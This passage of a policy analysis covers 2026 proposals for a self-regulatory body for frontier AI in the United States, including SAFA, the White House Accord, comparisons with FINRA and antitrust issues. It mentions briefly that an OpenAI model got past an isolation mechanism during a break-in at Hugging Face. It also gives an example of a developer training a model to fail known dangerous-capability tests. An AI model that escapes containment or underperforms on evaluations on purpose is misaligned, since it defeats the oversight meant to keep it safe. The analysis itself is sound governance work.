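Both studies have weaknesses. Seventeen experts can report what they have seen or suspect but cannot measure how often it happens. Citations reveal little about influence. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. However, one study of 854 rules found that agencies often cite a comment without changing anything in response. Many of the AI proposals in the 2026 study have not yet led to a regulation, so nobody can compare what companies asked for with what they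 got.

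## The 2026 plans for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI in the United States

Within five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, but they disagreed about whom the testers should answer to. By December, none of the plans had become law. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body with no government supervisor.

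### Three chief executives propose a regulator

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a federal agency modelled on the FAA that could, from its first day, block a model's release. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify companies and countries, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body like FINRA, under federal supervision.

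Even without these plans, the companies could no longer expect to operate freely. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. A company that faces sudden orders has a selfish reason to want a regulator with fixed rules, so the executives' support for regulation is weak evidence that they would write rules in the public's interest.

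OpenAI also cast doubt on the idea that the important knowledge is inside the companies. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in early June, it wrote that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A developer can measure whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but it may not know who is trying to make one. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint would also write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism".

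### How Hassabis's standards body would test models

Hassabis's body would first choose a set of benchmarks. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, and smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that involved national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

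Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding so that the body could "attract world-class technical talent" and afford the computing power for large tests. Developers would also help design the first tests. But in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wanted the body eventually to write "its own held-out tests independent of the Labs to prevent overfitting". Developers never see held-out tests in advance, which helps prevent a model from learning the particular questions on a test, so that its score no longer measures anything else.

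Suppose a developer helped write 50 of the 100 dangerous tasks in a test, and its model can do 30 of those 50 and 30 of the other 50. If the developer trains the model to fail the 50 tasks it knows, the score drops from 60 to 30, although the model has lost little of its general ability to do harm. A body that used its own secret tasks would still measure 60 per cent.

This plan treats regulators' ignorance as temporary. Eric Schmidt had argued in 2023 that nobody in government could get the rules right. Hassabis instead expected that an outside body with enough money would eventually be able to test models without the developers' help. He didn't say when, and a body that can borrow good tests from the companies has less reason to spend its budget on writing its own.

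The proposal won praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar and generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of Europe's code of practice, accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check that companies met the standards.

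### The draft order stalls and the companies plan SAFA

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC would have supervised the new body. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

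The White House drafted an executive order, which then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since officials may have withdrawn their support after Zuckerberg and Huang objected. According to the Chinese-language article, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

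OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

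SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify independent auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some thought CAISI, the government's testing office, lacked the resources for the work and wanted SAFA to supplement CAISI's work. The planners also had not settled who could join, and Stan found no description of what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

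The working group had discussed candidates for the top jobs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both would bring expertise, but METR has investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes would be moving from examining these companies to working for a body they set up. Few people have the necessary skills, so the same people can be evaluators, government advisers and industry advisers.

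SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December.

### The White House Accord of 29 September

Five days after The Information's report, President Trump hosted technology executives for lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Some reports call this agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the signatories, date and four main points are the same. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* both quote the sentence making every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", the first from the Accord and the second from the Joint Commitment.

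The Accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
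4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump defended the arrangement with a version of the expertise argument. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models" because they were so complex. Yet the Accord requires each company to let an outside auditor do much the same thing. Complexity alone can't explain why a government inspector couldn't judge the controls if a private auditor can.

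The third layer goes beyond the 2023 White House commitments, which did not provide for anyone to monitor compliance. But the Accord sets no limit on risk. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, so a company that accepts a 5 per cent chance of disaster could pass as long as its controls reliably kept the risk at that level. Responsible Care's outside certifiers had the same problem, because they checked management systems that had no emissions target.

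Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the measures. Their existing controls had not prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, during which an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that people at opposite ends of the industry's political debate read the Accord differently. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility".

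Two months later, on 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The six companies would set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and probably before SAFA exists to certify any auditors. Starting early may be sensible because auditors need time to learn how a company works. But it also lets each company pick the auditor it likes best, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. A common list of qualified auditors, or a rule that someone other than the company assigns them, would reduce that problem.

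### The plans compared with FINRA

| | FINRA | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's body | SAFA, as reported | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules or tests | FINRA, mostly with SEC approval | A federal agency | The body, at first in consultation with developers | SAFA would write standards; its role in testing is undecided | Each company for itself, with shared standards to follow |
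| Who pays | Brokers | Presumably the public | Mostly industry | Presumably the founding companies | Each company |
| Who sits on the board | More public than industry members | Not applicable | An independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Undecided | Each company's own independent directors |
| Is joining compulsory? | Yes, for most brokers who deal with the public | Yes | Not at first; later for US release | Undecided | No |
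| Who can block a release | Does not license AI; can expel a broker after SEC review | The agency, from the first day | The body, once passing is compulsory | Nobody, as far as is known | Only the company |
| Who supervises | SEC | The president and Congress | The federal government | No government body | No regulator; a White House task force sets deadlines |

SAFA's planners cite FINRA as their model, but the plan so far lacks the compulsory membership, power of expulsion and public supervisor that do most to make FINRA effective. Without them, SAFA would more closely resemble Responsible Care. Its founders could still add penalties, and leaving would become expensive if insurers or large customers began to require SAFA's approval. But there would still be no public body able to overrule SAFA when its members' interests differ from the public's.

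Critics doubt that FINRA itself works well enough. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA did not label any brokerage high-risk in the first year it had the power to do so, though the consultants identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The consulting firm advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it may have a stake in finding fault, but the former head of enforcement had no obvious reason to belittle his old department.

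An AI tester could also learn things that no FINRA examination of a stockbroker would reveal, such as a working method of attacking a power grid. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. They suggest three levels of disclosure from the outset: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government.

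### Who should pay for the definition of "safe"

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank, accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable solution. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute, so they know what government technical work requires. Their main objection is to industry money. They want to separate three jobs that Hassabis's proposal combines, and to pay for each differently:

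- Only neutral money should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- Industry can pay for shared testing equipment and software, which every evaluator would use.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public should carry out the evaluations. The authors suggest pairing RAND, which has experience with classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

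The CFR proposal says that "no dollar generated by an AI company should influence the process" of deciding how much risk is acceptable. It separates this decision from factual measurement. A faster computer helps a tester measure a model's hacking skill equally well whoever paid for it, but the decision about how much hacking skill is too much can depend on who pays. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board to address this, but the proposal warns that they may acquire their own conflicts of interest over time.

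Good testers are expensive, as Hassabis points out, but companies can fund a regulator without controlling the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through compulsory fees on the companies it regulates, and a reactor owner who dislikes an inspection cannot withhold the fee. If Congress charged frontier developers a tenth of 1 per cent of revenue, it would raise $100 million a year on combined revenue of $100 billion, more than the Institute for Progress's highest estimate of what CAISI needs. Under the strictest reading of the CFR proposal, even this money could not be used to write standards, though a company has little leverage over a tax it must pay.

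Neutral funding may also be hard to find. Congress can cut a public budget for political reasons, and much of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology. The companion CFR proposal is probably easier to adopt. Companies would commit several years of funding and access to their models, including those used only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. A company that disliked a finding would then have to break a public contract to punish the evaluator.

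Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more critical of self-regulation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he is concerned with making AI companies' decisions serve the public interest, the subject of the expertise argument's fourth premise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation to change the race between developers, because the American people now bear the consequences of unsafe decisions.

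The libertarian Cato Institute takes a more favorable view. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary agreement avoids the "federalization" that Cato sees in FINRA, but no one can enforce it.

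### Whether a federal agency would be too political

One defence of private standards rests mainly on the president's control over federal agencies, not on expertise. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, wrote *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* shortly after Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Gadinis says that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Gadinis concludes that any federal AI regulator would work for an official whom the president can fire at will.

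The White House's abrupt removal of a CAISI director and the freeze on Anthropic's models support this worry. Political control can also make a regulator too lenient. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is no evidence that the donation affected policy, but a regulator under the president's direct control would be less protected if a donor asked for a favour.

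Gadinis would model the AI body on the one that sets international accounting standards. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London, which for its first 25 years was "a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over, whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to that structure, but no say over the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. A similar board would write the requirements for AI, and a corps of auditors would check that each company had met them.

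This design has an advantage over SAFA because people who have left the industry would write the standards. But Gadinis's own history suggests that the club changed because it wanted the SEC to recognize its rules in the world's largest capital market. A private AI board would also need an outside authority whose recognition it wanted. A state government or the European Union could perhaps fill that role by accepting compliance with the board's standards as proof of compliance with its own law.

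Accounting's record with auditors is less encouraging. American accountants largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor had approved. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public oversight board, under the SEC, to inspect auditors. Taking rule-writers off company payrolls does not remove the politics either, since Büthe and Mattli found that even independent accounting standards favour some countries' companies over others.

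Gadinis also argues that governments usually follow what companies build, and that the EU AI Act copied companies' internal systems almost unchanged. Even if he is right about the procedures, it does not follow that governments should also defer to companies on how much risk is acceptable.

### Companies outside the planning group

The opposition from Meta and Nvidia shows that AI companies do not all have the same interest in regulation. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a rule that slowed the training of large models could reduce its sales. Meta competes with the three companies behind SAFA and would have to follow standards that its rivals had drafted. Both had questioned the need for new AI rules but signed the Accord in September, and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a beginning. They may have found the Accord easier to accept because it creates no new legal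 duties and lets each company manage its own controls.

Developers of open models fear having to follow rules that SAFA's founding members have already written. According to 李, Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside SAFA's first round of assessments, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment.

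A standard could exclude open models without mentioning them. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to repair a dangerous flaw within 48 hours of discovery. OpenAI could change the model on its own servers. A developer that had released its weights could publish a corrected version, but people who wanted to exploit the flaw would keep their old copies. This rule would look to open-model developers like the ski standard that no foreign manufacturer met. SAFA could reply that a flaw nobody can repair is more dangerous, and it might well be right. Outsiders would have trouble telling a justified requirement from a self-serving one if only the companies that could already meet it had voted on it.

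Hassabis partly anticipated this problem by reserving board seats for open-source representatives. Exempting less capable models would also spare most start-ups the expense. But Axios points out that a new company that reached the frontier would still face a process designed around the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that its larger rivals already have. In August, before SAFA became public, the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that this caused discontent among smaller labs.

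### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a standards body is a set of agreements among competitors. On 18 September 2026, three days after OpenAI confirmed the talks, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

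The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and rivals can say similar things in public without having made one. Companies may also lawfully lobby for a law that would restrict them all. Amodei therefore takes little legal risk by asking Congress to impose a waiting period on every developer. The risk would be much greater if he and his competitors promised one another to wait.

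Such a promise may be illegal even if the motive is good. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. This was an expertise argument, and the engineers did know how buildings fail. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in 1978, holding that Congress had already chosen competition and that an industry could not override that choice on the grounds that it considered competition dangerous.

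The White House's suggestion that the companies first agree among themselves gives them little protection from antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. FINRA is in a stronger position because federal securities law provides for its rules and the SEC reviews them, whereas SAFA would have no comparable statute. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court held that even securities law shields self-regulation from antitrust claims only as far as is necessary to make that law work.

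Antitrust law can also protect outsiders. In the 1980s a private association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lawful lobbying, and the plastic manufacturer kept the damages a jury had awarded it. An open-model developer could bring a similar claim if SAFA's founders packed a vote against it. Since 2004, US law has limited the damages that standards bodies can face if they are open, balance the interests of their participants and allow appeals. This gives SAFA a financial reason to admit outsiders, but the limit does not cover participating companies, so its founders could still be sued individually.

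Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom a business group questioned in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026). Guidance is probably enough for much of what SAFA plans to do. Sharing a method for detecting deception or a format for incident reports restricts competition very little. An agreement to delay new models would restrict it directly, so a law passed by Congress would be a safer basis for it for the companies and a more legitimate one for everyone else.

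### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to use private expertise without letting companies regulate themselves. They accept that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public goals into detailed rules, but argue that self-regulation fails to make AI companies accountable to the public.

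Under their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, including how much risk is acceptable, and licenses several private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one licensed regulator and obey it. The regulators' specialists work out how to meet the government's goals, and the regulators compete for business by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to do so. The government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that falls short.

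A private regulator could also compete by being lenient, since the companies it regulates are its customers. Suppose leniency earns it an extra $10 million in a year and its licence is worth $100 million. If the government has a better than 10 per cent chance of discovering the leniency that year and withdrawing the licence, the regulator can expect to lose more than it gains. But suppose the government withdraws the licence only after an accident, and leniency raises the yearly chance of one from 0.6 to 5 per cent. Leniency then adds about $4.4 million to the regulator's expected loss, which is less than the $10 million it earns. Licensing therefore suits frequent, visible harms better than rare catastrophes. To prevent those, the government would need its own inspectors to examine the regulators' work.

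Thomas's article in Lawfare proposes instead that AI companies regulate one another under a statute. The statute could provide compulsory membership, a public supervisor and protection for members from antitrust claims, none of which SAFA has. Rivals would also make unusually capable inspectors, because an Anthropic engineer knows where an OpenAI model is likely to go wrong and, unlike OpenAI's own staff, has no reason to hide it.

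Every frontier developer benefits from catching a rival's violation, but when developers write the rules together, they may all benefit from a lenient limit on risk. Rivals can also cooperate to enforce a norm that harms the public, as Nasdaq's dealers did when they harassed colleagues who offered investors better prices. Companies could more safely inspect one another if an elected or publicly appointed body set the risk limit. They would still have to protect trade secrets, perhaps by lending engineers to an inspection team for a year or two, as nuclear utilities do, and barring them from returning at once to similar work. This protection would be harder to enforce in AI because engineers cannot forget a rival's training methods once they have seen them.
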